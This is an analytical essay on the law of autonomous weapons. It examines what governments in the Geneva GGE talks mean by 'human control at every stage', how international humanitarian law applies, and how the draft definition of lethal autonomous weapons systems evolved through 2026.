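# Human control at every stage as a legal standard for autonomous weapons

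## Autonomous weapons, the rules of attack and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The person who activates it knows what kind of target it should strike and roughly where, but usually not which particular object will trigger it or when. Such weapons, some of them very crude, have been in service for decades. Most governments now agree that humans must keep control over them, but disagree about what that control consists of and when someone must exercise it, from the weapon's design to the moment it strikes.

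UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The definition above follows *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva. The group settled on a slightly different wording in September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, leaves out the word "identify". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A sensor picks up heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes if the reading fits a general "target profile". None of this requires artificial intelligence, so a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon under this definition.

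### Three weapons

The easiest case is the gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The crew has only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so they switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it fires at anything with the speed and course of a missile. The targets are clearly military, the sea around the ship is often empty, and a sailor watches the display and can suspend firing. Governments have few disputes over these guns. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised guns that defend crewed ships against fast or massed attacks.

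The loitering munition is a harder case. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on, and some models search for radar emissions. The operator chooses the area and the type of radar, then launches the munition. Forty minutes later it may have found an air-defence radar in an open field, the same model of radar parked beside a clinic, or nothing. The operator has chosen only a class of objects, from which the machine selects the one to attack. The American directive makes the same distinction. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target selected by an operator, but not a model of tank. The ICRC counts certain loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use, and worries that they are part of a trend towards offensive systems with a broader range of targets.

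The third weapon is a drone whose pilot steers it by video towards a truck. Jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, and the drone's software tracks the truck and flies into it. This drone is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not count by itself. The Department of Defense would call it semi-autonomous for the same reason. But if the truck disappears behind a barn and the software looks for another vehicle like it, the machine has selected the target, though a witness on the ground could not tell the difference. Even in the first case, the pilot can do nothing if a school bus pulls up alongside the truck after the link is lost, so a weapon can fall outside the definition of autonomy even though no one can control it in its last seconds.

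### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps in different ways. Eight steps are enough to examine where a human is involved, and the radar-hunting munition illustrates each of them.

1. Planning: a commander decides to attack the enemy's air defences and collects intelligence about them.
2. Choice of weapon: the staff prefer a loitering munition to artillery or a crewed aircraft.
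3. Setting of limits: they fix the search area, the time in the air, the types of radar that count as targets and the number of strikes.
4. Activation: an operator launches the munition, which from then on needs nobody.
5. Search: its sensors sweep the area for signals.
6. Selection: its software matches one signal to the target profile and settles on that emitter.
7. Engagement: the munition dives and explodes.
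8. Assessment: people find out what it hit and decide whether to strike again.

Diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the "critical functions". An autonomous weapon carries these out on its own, from search to engagement. Human control is easy to imagine, and nobody objects to it, in everything up to activation and in the assessment afterwards.

States have disagreed about whether the Geneva group's draft should include the word "identify". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded the argument at an online meeting of the group in May 2025, when the draft said only "select and engage". Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted to restore "identify". The United States said the word would exclude old contact mines, which the text was never meant to cover, because they explode when touched without identifying anything. Austria replied that it would also exclude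 four of the five loitering munitions that the group's chair had used as examples. The ICRC holds that identification and selection are mostly a single process and that adding a second word only opens a loophole.

This affects how many weapons the text will cover, because each function added to the definition excludes weapons that don't perform it. Japan asked a question that bears more directly on control. At which of the two stages, identification or selection, does anyone determine that the target is a military objective? If this happens at identification, and software does the identifying, an officer who approves a target from the resulting list is approving a legal finding that no person has made. By December 2025, the draft again included "identify".

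### Three rules that every attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the three IHL rules that matter most here. Some states, including Türkiye, have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds the same principles in customary law.

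The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The rule of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions (Article 57) requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that keep civilian harm low, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

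Distinction poses the least difficulty for the radar munition, because an air-defence radar is military by nature and remains so from launch to impact. Proportionality depends on who is near the radar when the munition strikes, which the operator cannot see from the launch site. The duty to cancel, which the ICRC lists in its online casebook under Article 57(2)(b), presupposes that someone can notice a change in circumstances and act on it.

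These duties fall on people. Article 57(2) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the GGE on LAWS stated in its draft that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still make the legal judgements, many of them before activation, when the strike's time, place and victim are not yet settled. The demand for human control grew out of this difficulty, although the words "human control" appear in none of the three articles.

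### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

"Meaningful human control", the phrase that has dominated the debate, comes from Article 36, a small British non-governmental organisation named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on the legal review of new weapons. In March 2013 a junior defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from the minister's own department described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and, if the system assessed the legal principles properly, "entirely legal".

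Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared the two statements. It argued that a promise of "human control" rules nothing out, since nobody envisages an autonomous weapon for which no human sets any parameters. The control had to be meaningful and apply to individual attacks. Article 36 named three requirements and left room for others. First, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its consequences. Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that the control must be more than a person pressing a button because a computer says so.

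In that first paper, Article 36 had already acknowledged that weapons like the ship's gun exist, and that the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it is active. It objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. It also accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. The concept therefore applied to the individual attack from the start, but the paper did not clearly define where one attack ends and another begins. For example, it does not settle whether a munition that destroys three radars in an hour has made one attack or three.

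UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that people soon began repeating the phrase without its last three words, "over individual attacks". It asked whether they meant control over weapon systems, over the critical functions or over individual attacks. A navy can control a weapon system very well, in the sense of storing, testing and maintaining it, without having any say in what it hits in a particular attack.

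Diplomats continued to support the phrase after it became less precise. By 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control* (2018), virtually all states in the Geneva talks held that human control over the use of force must continue. A few said "intervention" or "judgment" instead of "control", and those who wanted a qualifier chose among "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate". Three rival wordings have remained in use.

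The American wording is older than Article 36's. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), issued in November of that year, already used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in 2023, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described it as a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. The directive requires weapons to be designed to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgment. This requirement falls first on engineers, and a commander can exercise judgment just once, before launch.

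"Human responsibility" is a different requirement. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. That principle is hard to dispute, but it only determines who must answer for an attack afterwards, not what anyone could have done at the time. A commander can be responsible for a munition she had no means of stopping, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite on the other side of town.

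The third rival, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is the Geneva compromise. It combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and lets the amount and timing of control vary with the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Varella recorded Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among its supporters in May 2025. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred to include the word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Human Rights Watch (2025) kept "meaningful human control" and treated the new phrase as a related concept.

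### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. Its members set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2016. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the group's task since 2023 has been to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. It could still be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts, known as the rolling text.

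Consensus here means that no member objects, so any member can block a text, including Russia and the United States, which have both resisted new binding rules. This favours wording that each delegation can accept under its own interpretation.

Most participants favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the use of the rest. In the December 2025 draft, the first tier covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Existing law already forbids much of what this tier covers. Under the second tier, states should maintain human control over weapons that remain lawful by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it neutralises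 itself.

By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The GGE adopted its report on 4 September, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Foulkes reported in *Killer robots* (2026) that the review conference in November agreed on further work but no binding rules.

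### A speed limit or reasonable care

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. The legislature fixes its content in advance, and a camera can check whether a driver has kept to it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The driver has to work out what it requires in fog or outside a school, and a court decides afterwards whether she got it right. The speed limit prohibits driving harmlessly at 55 on an empty road at dawn, yet allows driving recklessly at 50 on ice. A reasonable care standard treats both cases properly, but drivers learn exactly what it requires only afterwards, and two courts may judge the same case differently.

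The law of war contains both rules and standards. The ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness is a rule. Proportionality is a standard, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage and commanders must judge for themselves what is "excessive".

Human control could be written as a rule or as a standard. A rule might forbid a weapon from striking any target that a person has not approved within the last five minutes. An inspector with access to the logs could check compliance, but the rule would make the ship's gun useless against a missile that appears twenty seconds before impact. A standard of "context-appropriate" control would easily allow the gun, and perhaps the loitering munition and the drone as well, depending on who judges. Courts judge reasonable care on the roads and have a very large stock of decided cases to draw on, whereas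 a commander's use of force is judged by a military lawyer on the same side and, on rare occasions, by a tribunal years later.

Several objections raised in Geneva are objections to legal standards in general. Varella reported Russia's complaint that the phrase is subjective, and the American complaint that combining judgment and control in a single term leaves more room for different readings. These objections alone are not enough to reject the phrase, because "excessive" in the proportionality rule is just as open to interpretation and armed forces have worked with it for decades. South Korea made a stronger objection. It accepted that new rules are needed, but insisted that they be clear enough to be effective and asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. The phrase has had only a few years of drafting, while proportionality has been given content by decades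 of manuals, training and argument. Article 36 answered at the same meeting that the phrase is only an "overarching shorthand" and that more specific obligations must supply its substance. The December 2025 draft supplies some of it by naming duration, area and number of engagements as things to limit, but it gives no figure for any of them.

Adding "at every stage" to such a phrase may loosen it, because the stages need defining as well. South Africa told the May 2025 meeting that control means human oversight throughout the targeting process. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary. In September 2026, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye accepted the references to control and human judgment on the understanding that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government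 can endorse the words without choosing between a loose interpretation and a strict one. The loosest is satisfied if engineers test the radar munition well, lawyers review it and an officer draws a sensible search area. The strictest requires a person to directly control every shot, so nobody could launch that munition at all.

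## What states mean by human control at every stage

Governments that ask for human control at every stage can mean different things, because "stage" and "control" each have more than one meaning in the Geneva talks.

A stage can be a period in the weapon's life. Engineers design it, a ministry tests and buys it, lawyers review it, soldiers train with it and use it, and afterwards someone investigates what it hit. The whole process may take twenty years. A stage can also be a step in a single attack, such as choosing the weapon or setting limits, and these steps take hours or days. Some diplomats mean the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, which a radar-hunting munition may complete within seconds of picking up a signal. Others mean the time between activation and impact, perhaps forty minutes for that munition, when a person may or may not be able to communicate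 with it.

Control is direct if a person acts on the weapon while it selects and engages targets, for instance by approving a target or pressing an abort button. It is indirect if people set limits beforehand on targets, area, time and number of attacks, and the weapon then works within them. Four senses of "stage" and two of "control" make eight combinations, which reduce to three readings.

| What "stage" refers to | Indirect control | Direct control |
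|---|---|---|
| Periods in the weapon's life, from design to review | Life-cycle reading | Possible only while the weapon is in use |
| Steps of an attack, from planning to assessment | Life-cycle reading, applied to one operation | Every-step reading |
| Critical functions: identify, select, engage | Life-cycle reading, with limits on what the weapon may select | Every-step reading |
| Time from activation to impact | Life-cycle reading, with limits that stay in force, such as a timer | Continuous reading |

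Under the life-cycle reading, humans have some control task in each period from design through use and review, but the task varies by period. Under the every-step reading, a person decides or approves each step of an attack, including identification, selection and engagement. Under the continuous reading, a person directs the weapon, or can immediately override it, from activation to impact.

The every-step and continuous readings are both strict, but a weapon can meet one without meeting the other. A sailor who watches the ship's gun and can suspend its fire meets the continuous reading, at least formally, without approving any individual missile as a target. A drone pilot who picks out a truck and orders the strike meets the every-step reading, but not the continuous one if jamming then cuts the link and nobody can call the drone back. A government that wants a strict rule must therefore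 decide whether to require a human decision on each target, a human ability to stop the weapon, or both.

### The chair's three questions

In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the GGE, tried to find out which of these readings states had in mind. He put three questions to an online meeting on 28 May, and Human Rights Watch noted that he had first asked them in Geneva in March. The first was whether international humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages. The second was whether states, by using the term "context-appropriate", accept that people can control certain systems, or act in certain situations, more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The third was which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary and when. A state can hardly answer yes to both of the first two questions,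 so together they separate the strict readings from the life-cycle reading.

A week earlier the chair had circulated a background paper, which Reaching Critical Will lists in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Human Rights Watch found the questions about direct and indirect control hard to answer without a clearer idea of what the two terms mean. The background paper implied that a kill switch is direct control and a pre-set limit is indirect control, but left it unclear whether these were the only examples. Human Rights Watch added that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that a limit becomes less useful the further ahead someone sets it. It said people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before".

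South Africa gave what sounds like the strictest answer of any state at the meeting. It described context-appropriate control as direct operation of, and engagement with, the weapon, so that human oversight continues throughout the targeting process. This description is consistent with the every-step reading, in the second row of the table on the right, but doesn't settle it. Oversight is weaker than approval, since an officer can oversee a process by watching a screen without approving anything. South Africa also spoke of humans deciding when, how and under what conditions autonomous weapons may be used. If a person had to approve every selection, there would be no autonomous weapons for those conditions to apply to.

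Austria told the meeting that control is always needed, in both the development and engagement phases. It added that indirect control does not have to come earlier in time, and differs from direct control in quality. For example, a boundary that an officer draws before launch still confines the munition forty minutes later. Austria had already set out its idea of control in its submission to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's report on governments' views. It combined a functional understanding of the weapon, an adequate assessment of the context, and whatever limits on duration, area, number of engagements and types of target follow from these. A commander can do all of this before launch. Austria thus wants control to be effective at the moment of engagement, but does not insist that anyone exercise it then.

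Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered no to the first question. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages targets, and Australia said that control need not occur at the same time as those functions. France, which gave the fullest account, placed control in development and programming, and in the operational framework, meaning rules of engagement and a mission limited in time, space and objectives. France also said that the operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivation, "if necessary and when it is feasible". The feasibility condition weakens the requirement considerably, because deactivation is least feasible when the weapon is distant or jammed.

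Finland had made a similar point a year earlier, in a footnote to its submission to the United Nations. It wrote that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", as long as compliance with the law is ensured another way.

Russia also accepted that control can take forms other than direct control. It listed limits on types of target, duration, area and scale; tests in real operating conditions; and timely intervention and deactivation, though most people would call intervention and deactivation direct control. Much of this overlaps with the French list, but Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A government could then choose tests and a time limit, leave out deactivation, and still claim that it controls the weapon.

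Varella recorded the ICRC's view that a user must control a weapon's effects but does not need direct physical control of the weapon at all times. A gunner cannot control a shell in flight, but knows roughly where it will land and what is there. This is harder with a munition that chooses among targets, because the user has to know enough about everything in the search area that might set it off. The ICRC would secure this control through the combination of prohibitions and restrictions in the GGE's draft, and so leaves less to national choice than Russia does.

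The third question, about context, drew the most concrete answers. Ireland suggested that weapons in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, might need less direct control than weapons in towns. It wanted more human judgement where targets are hard to tell apart, for instance where some soldiers are wounded or surrendering and others are still fighting. It also considered the technology's capabilities and the system's predictability relevant. France added how a system learns, what data it uses, and whether targets and surroundings might change over time. Human Rights Watch objected to this reasoning because a weapon, once it exists, is likely to spread or be misused. A navy can also use a munition bought for the open sea in a harbour, for example. Human Rights Watch therefore argued that the level of human control should decide which contexts are acceptable, and not the reverse.

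### Judgement and control

Delegations distinguished between judgement and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For South Africa, judgement is the higher-level decision about whether and how to use an autonomous weapon, and control is the direct engagement with the weapon that follows. It wanted a future text to set out both "the responsibility of engaging a target, and the responsibility of authorising its use".

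Australia also distinguishes judgement from control. It means much the same by judgement as South Africa does, which is the decisions of commanders and others in the chain of command, such as whether to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. But in Australia's account, control measures determine the weapon's effects and include design, testing and the setting of parameters. Much of that control is finished before any commander has seen the target area, whereas South Africa places control after a commander has authorised the weapon. If both accepted a rule that requires control at every stage, South Africa could expect a person to be at a console, while Australia could expect a thorough test programme.

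Other delegations fell between these two. The United Kingdom defined judgement as the ability to decide, or to form an objective opinion, about what action to take. It defined control as the means of ensuring human intervention across the life cycle and of limiting the weapon's effects in use. Mexico put judgement first, partly in the abstract, about whether a weapon is lawful by nature, and partly for a given context. Control is then added to judgement, and includes the ability to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed. Brazil called the two notions different but interlinked. Germany separated them less sharply because it thinks that the people who control algorithms and operations exercise judgement in doing so. Canada's 2024 submission had avoided choosing between the two terms by using "involvement" for both.

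The distinction between judgement and control affects the strict readings because a person can exercise judgement without a link to the weapon. A commander can weigh an attack carefully and then launch a weapon she cannot recall. Requiring human judgement at every stage would be far less demanding for the people who design radios and abort switches than requiring human control. The joint term does not settle whether each stage needs both.

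Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command and control. This includes making sure that a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular with regard to "the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". This wording covers all three critical functions, but the human's task is to assess their effects. An officer can do that before launch, at least when the draft's limits on area and time make those effects foreseeable. The wording therefore doesn't require a person to approve each selection, and a delegation that wanted this would have to propose a change.

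### "All stages" and "at all times" in the submissions of 2024

The submissions to the Secretary-General are the largest collection of governments' own written views on the subject. The General Assembly had asked for views on topics including the role of humans in the use of force. In *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), Automated Decision Research counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states, of which 36 supported some standard of human control. The group, which monitors state positions for the campaign against these weapons, warns that its short summaries may contain minor translation errors.

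Most states that used words like "throughout" were referring to the weapon's life cycle. The Netherlands wanted humans to retain a certain level of judgement and control over autonomous weapons "throughout the different stages of their life cycle". New Zealand asked for "sufficient human control or oversight throughout the life cycle", and Automated Decision Research summarises the positions of Peru and the Philippines in similar terms. Canada wrote that a weapons system must always have a degree of human involvement, and argued that removing people from part of the life cycle would make it hard to trace responsibility for decisions.

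Bulgaria came closest to defining the life-cycle reading. It said humans must keep control "at the various phases of research and development, validation, deployment and use", and primarily in the targeting cycle, but can exercise it "in a distinct way during the different phases". Before every mission, someone must approve rules of engagement that set limits in time and space. In this sense, an engineer who checks the training data and an officer who draws the search area years later are both exercising control, even if neither is watching when the munition attacks.

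Some statements that appear to support human control throughout the life cycle give it only limited support. France and Luxembourg wanted states to take "appropriate measures" throughout the life cycle, of which human control is only one. Automated Decision Research says Japan put great emphasis on human control throughout the life cycle. In the version of its statement that the United Nations printed, however, Japan mentioned design, development, testing and deployment only when it discussed risk assessments and mitigation. Its passage on human involvement is about commanders and operators being able to use a weapon as they intend.

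The GGE's 2023 consensus report, which India quoted at length, also contains the phrase "throughout the life cycle", but applies it to states' duty to ensure compliance with international law. A separate conclusion states that control is needed to uphold compliance, but does not specify when. The group's members had therefore agreed that control is needed, but not that it is needed throughout the life cycle.

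Norway used the broadest wording, seeking measures to preserve human control "at all times, in all circumstances and across the entire life cycle". The requirements it then listed fall short of direct human control until the weapon explodes, which the wording alone could mean. Humans must understand the weapon, set its rules of use and limit its mission in time, space and objectives. They must be able to monitor its reliability and usability during deployment, and must approve any substantial change to the mission. Norway had also signed a working paper with six other European states under which commanders may assign the critical functions to a weapon within a specific framework, which excludes the every-step reading. Norway did not say whether "at all times" requires an operator who can override the weapon at any moment.

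Germany also wrote that regulation should ensure "that human control is retained at all times", and that humans have to be "continuously able to exercise control". But it described control as a framework that includes measures against bias, operator training, rules of engagement, legal review and self-destruct devices. It also accepted that the Patriot, an air-defence missile system, must be able to run without human intervention after activation when time is short, and classed it as automatic rather than autonomous. In May 2025 it stated that control comes mostly before target selection. Despite the wording about continuous control, these positions place Germany firmly in the life-cycle reading.

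Costa Rica's submission, which the United Nations translated from Spanish, calls for an approach that ensures "meaningful human control at all stages", but it does not define the stages. The same sentence goes on to transparency and explainability as remedies for bias, which suggests that the stages cover the weapon's whole life from design onwards. Elsewhere, Costa Rica asked for the ability to adjust targets to the environment and to deactivate the system when necessary, and for a ban on weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful control. Those demands concern the time of use, so the phrase could also refer only to stages of use.

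Ireland and Mexico wanted human control to extend further into the attack itself. Ireland called for "full control", with the ability to "intervene, interrupt and deactivate" weapons "throughout their life cycles", and listed the inability to interrupt a weapon's autonomous mode among its acute concerns. Mexico asked for "constant monitoring to ensure intervention where necessary". It also wanted humans who know the operational context to give decisions substantive, not just nominal, approval. Both submissions come close to the continuous reading. At a meeting in May 2025, however, Ireland allowed for less direct control at sea, and Mexico said the level of judgement or control could vary with the context.

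A few governments focused on the decision to use force. Moldova, as quoted by Automated Decision Research, did not want to give a machine the authority to use lethal force, and wanted a human being to judge that the use of force was legitimate, moral and legal "in each individual case". This comes closest of the submissions to the every-step reading, but a "case" could be one target or a whole attack on several. El Salvador said the law of armed conflict calls for "real-time assessments during hostilities" and significant human control. This suggests that a human must make assessments at the time of the attack, but it leaves unclear whether someone must assess each target as the weapon finds it.

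Italy's submission is harder to classify. It called the human element crucial for the entire life cycle, which is the loose reading. For a weapon to escape a ban, however, it wrote that it would be sufficient for a human operator to keep "at least the final crucial function", the decision whether to apply force to a target already identified and selected. This is only a sufficient condition, but "at least" makes it sound like a minimum, which the radar munition would not meet. Italy was also among the states that signed the working paper with Norway, which lets commanders assign engagement itself to the weapon. Either Italy did not mean the minimum strictly or it had not reconciled the two documents.

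Pakistan's proposal is the clearest. It defined autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does and called for a ban on some of them. For the rest, it required that a human user be able to "intervene, interrupt and deactivate the system during all stages of use", and that there be "effective supervision and oversight during operations at all times". The stages are explicitly stages of use, so the life-cycle reading does not fit, and the control is direct. The weapon may select and strike targets on its own as long as someone is supervising it and can stop it. This is the milder form of the continuous reading, because it requires a power to override the weapon but not constant direction.

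Pakistan did not ask for a person to approve each target. Instead, it would restrict these weapons to targets that are military by nature and to areas without concentrations of civilians. It also did not explain what should happen if jamming cuts the link. Taken literally, its rule would forbid the radar munition from continuing its search once the operator could no longer reach it, even over an empty desert.

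### How many states hold the strongest reading

Of the governments discussed here, only Pakistan has demonstrably asked for continuous control, and it asked only for a power to override. None of the others has clearly asked for a person to steer the weapon all the way to impact, or to approve identification, selection and engagement separately.

At least seventeen other states have used words that, taken alone, would allow a strict reading. Eleven of them have accepted something looser, in the same document or elsewhere: Austria, Bulgaria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The words used by the other six (Costa Rica, El Salvador, Moldova, Peru, the Philippines and South Africa) could be read either way.

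Four of those six, all but Moldova and South Africa, also belong to the group behind a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. In its joint submission to the United Nations, the group called for "context-based human judgment and control" and combined limits on targets, duration, area and scale with human intervention and deactivation. These four would probably not insist on direct control in every case. The evidence for counting South Africa as a strict state is thin, since it consists of one oral statement in Varella's summary.

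By contrast, at least six states (Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, Germany and Russia) have said that control need not always be direct or constant. Germany is on both lists, so the phrase "at all times" alone does not show that a state requires direct or constant control. Israel, South Korea and the United States doubt that human control should be a general standard at all. South Korea wrote that the degree of human involvement "is not necessarily a requirement" for compliance with the law, according to Automated Decision Research.

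The later documents reveal no bloc of strict states. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in early 2026 a few participants wanted the text to emphasise that humans must always retain judgement and control over the critical functions. But they spoke as observers, a category that includes campaign groups as well as states outside the convention. *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by several states, noted "growing convergence" around context-appropriate judgement and control, a standard that does not specify how much direct control is required.

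In September 2025, Pakistan and 41 other states said in a joint statement that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Norway among the signatories. The statement called the draft a work in progress, so Pakistan conceded nothing by signing. But Pakistan was prepared to start from a text built on context-appropriate control, without first securing a human override at all stages of use.

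## Whether a weapon can be autonomous and under human control at every stage

Some opponents of the standard need no evidence about particular weapons, because they think the words contradict each other. Their argument has four premises.

1. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention.
2. The standard requires human control at every stage.
3. Identification, selection and engagement are stages.
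4. To control a function, a human has to intervene in it.

If all four premises are true, no autonomous weapon can meet the standard, and "human control at every stage" would in effect ban autonomous weapons. The reasoning is valid as long as each word keeps its meaning throughout, so a government that wants both the standard and some autonomous weapons has to reject a premise. The second premise just states the standard, but the other three are open to doubt.

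### What paragraph 25 covers

The first premise depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The GGE defined the term in paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examined on EJIL: Talk!. The definition covers one or more weapons combined with technological parts, all "operating together", if the whole is "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, while no human operator intervenes.

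The premise concerns what a weapon does, whereas paragraph 25 concerns what it can do. On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair read out the understanding on which the group had worked, and the United Nations published a machine transcript. Under that understanding, neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to take these into account but had not adopted them. The test for the manner of engagement is also capability, so a ship's gun that normally shoots down missiles is covered if it could also kill the pilot of an aircraft.

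Sari criticises the expressions "operating together" and "capable" in the paragraph. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded anything a weapon could work without. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the sensor that finds a target and the launcher that fires at it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word "capable" widens the scope further. A sensor that might contribute to an autonomous attack could count as part of a weapon and need a legal review, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this. Such a wide scope would also make the standard harder to apply,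 since people cannot easily plan how to control a weapon whose parts they cannot list.

Someone always sets the parameters of the target. For example, engineers build a library of radar signals, and an officer decides which of them a munition may attack. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes the widespread assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets, but match what their sensors detect against a profile that people have written. If setting these parameters were enough to exclude a weapon from the definition of an autonomous weapon, the definition would cover almost nothing. The GGE on LAWS therefore stated in its December 2025 draft that a system remains within the definition even if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

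The June 2026 draft added that a system falls outside the definition when the people who plan, order or carry out the attack have themselves chosen "the specific target or group of targets". The chair explained in September that planners have determined the targets themselves if they have identified a particular formation, but not if they have named a class of objects and left the system to find members of it. Sari defends this boundary in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute. Someone who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets still doesn't know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

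These two tests can give different answers. A system meets the definition because of what it can do, but seems to fall outside it because of what people do in a given attack. Suppose the crew of the ship's gun switch off its automatic mode for a day and approve every shot. If the gun is still an autonomous weapon that day, because it could fire by itself, then an autonomous weapon has met even the every-step reading and the argument fails. If the crew's choice of each target takes the gun out of the definition, the argument holds, but its conclusion is weaker, because the standard would forbid a way of using the gun and the navy could keep the gun itself. Keeping it would be of little help to the navy, which bought the automatic mode for missiles that leave no time for approval. In Sari's view, putting a human back in before each engagement slows the process and defeats its purpose.

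### The dispute over "identify"

The third premise treats identification, selection and engagement as separate stages, although the GGE never settled what the first two are. Sari's working paper traces how the wording changed.

| Date | Functions that the weapon performs without a human |
|---|---|
| 2015 (ICRC definition) | Select, which includes detecting, identifying and tracking; and attack |
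| 2019 | Identification, selection *or* engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select *and* engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify *and/or* select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | Identify, select *and* engage |

If the definition joins the functions with "or", a weapon is autonomous if it performs any one of them alone. With "and", the weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs any one of them. Some delegations wanted "and" because they feared the group would otherwise regulate homing missiles and other weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. Others replied that an officer with only nominal control, who approves whatever the machine proposes, could then exempt a weapon from every rule in the text.

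The ICRC had treated identification as part of selection, but in September 2025 it proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile. The December draft restored the word without the definition.

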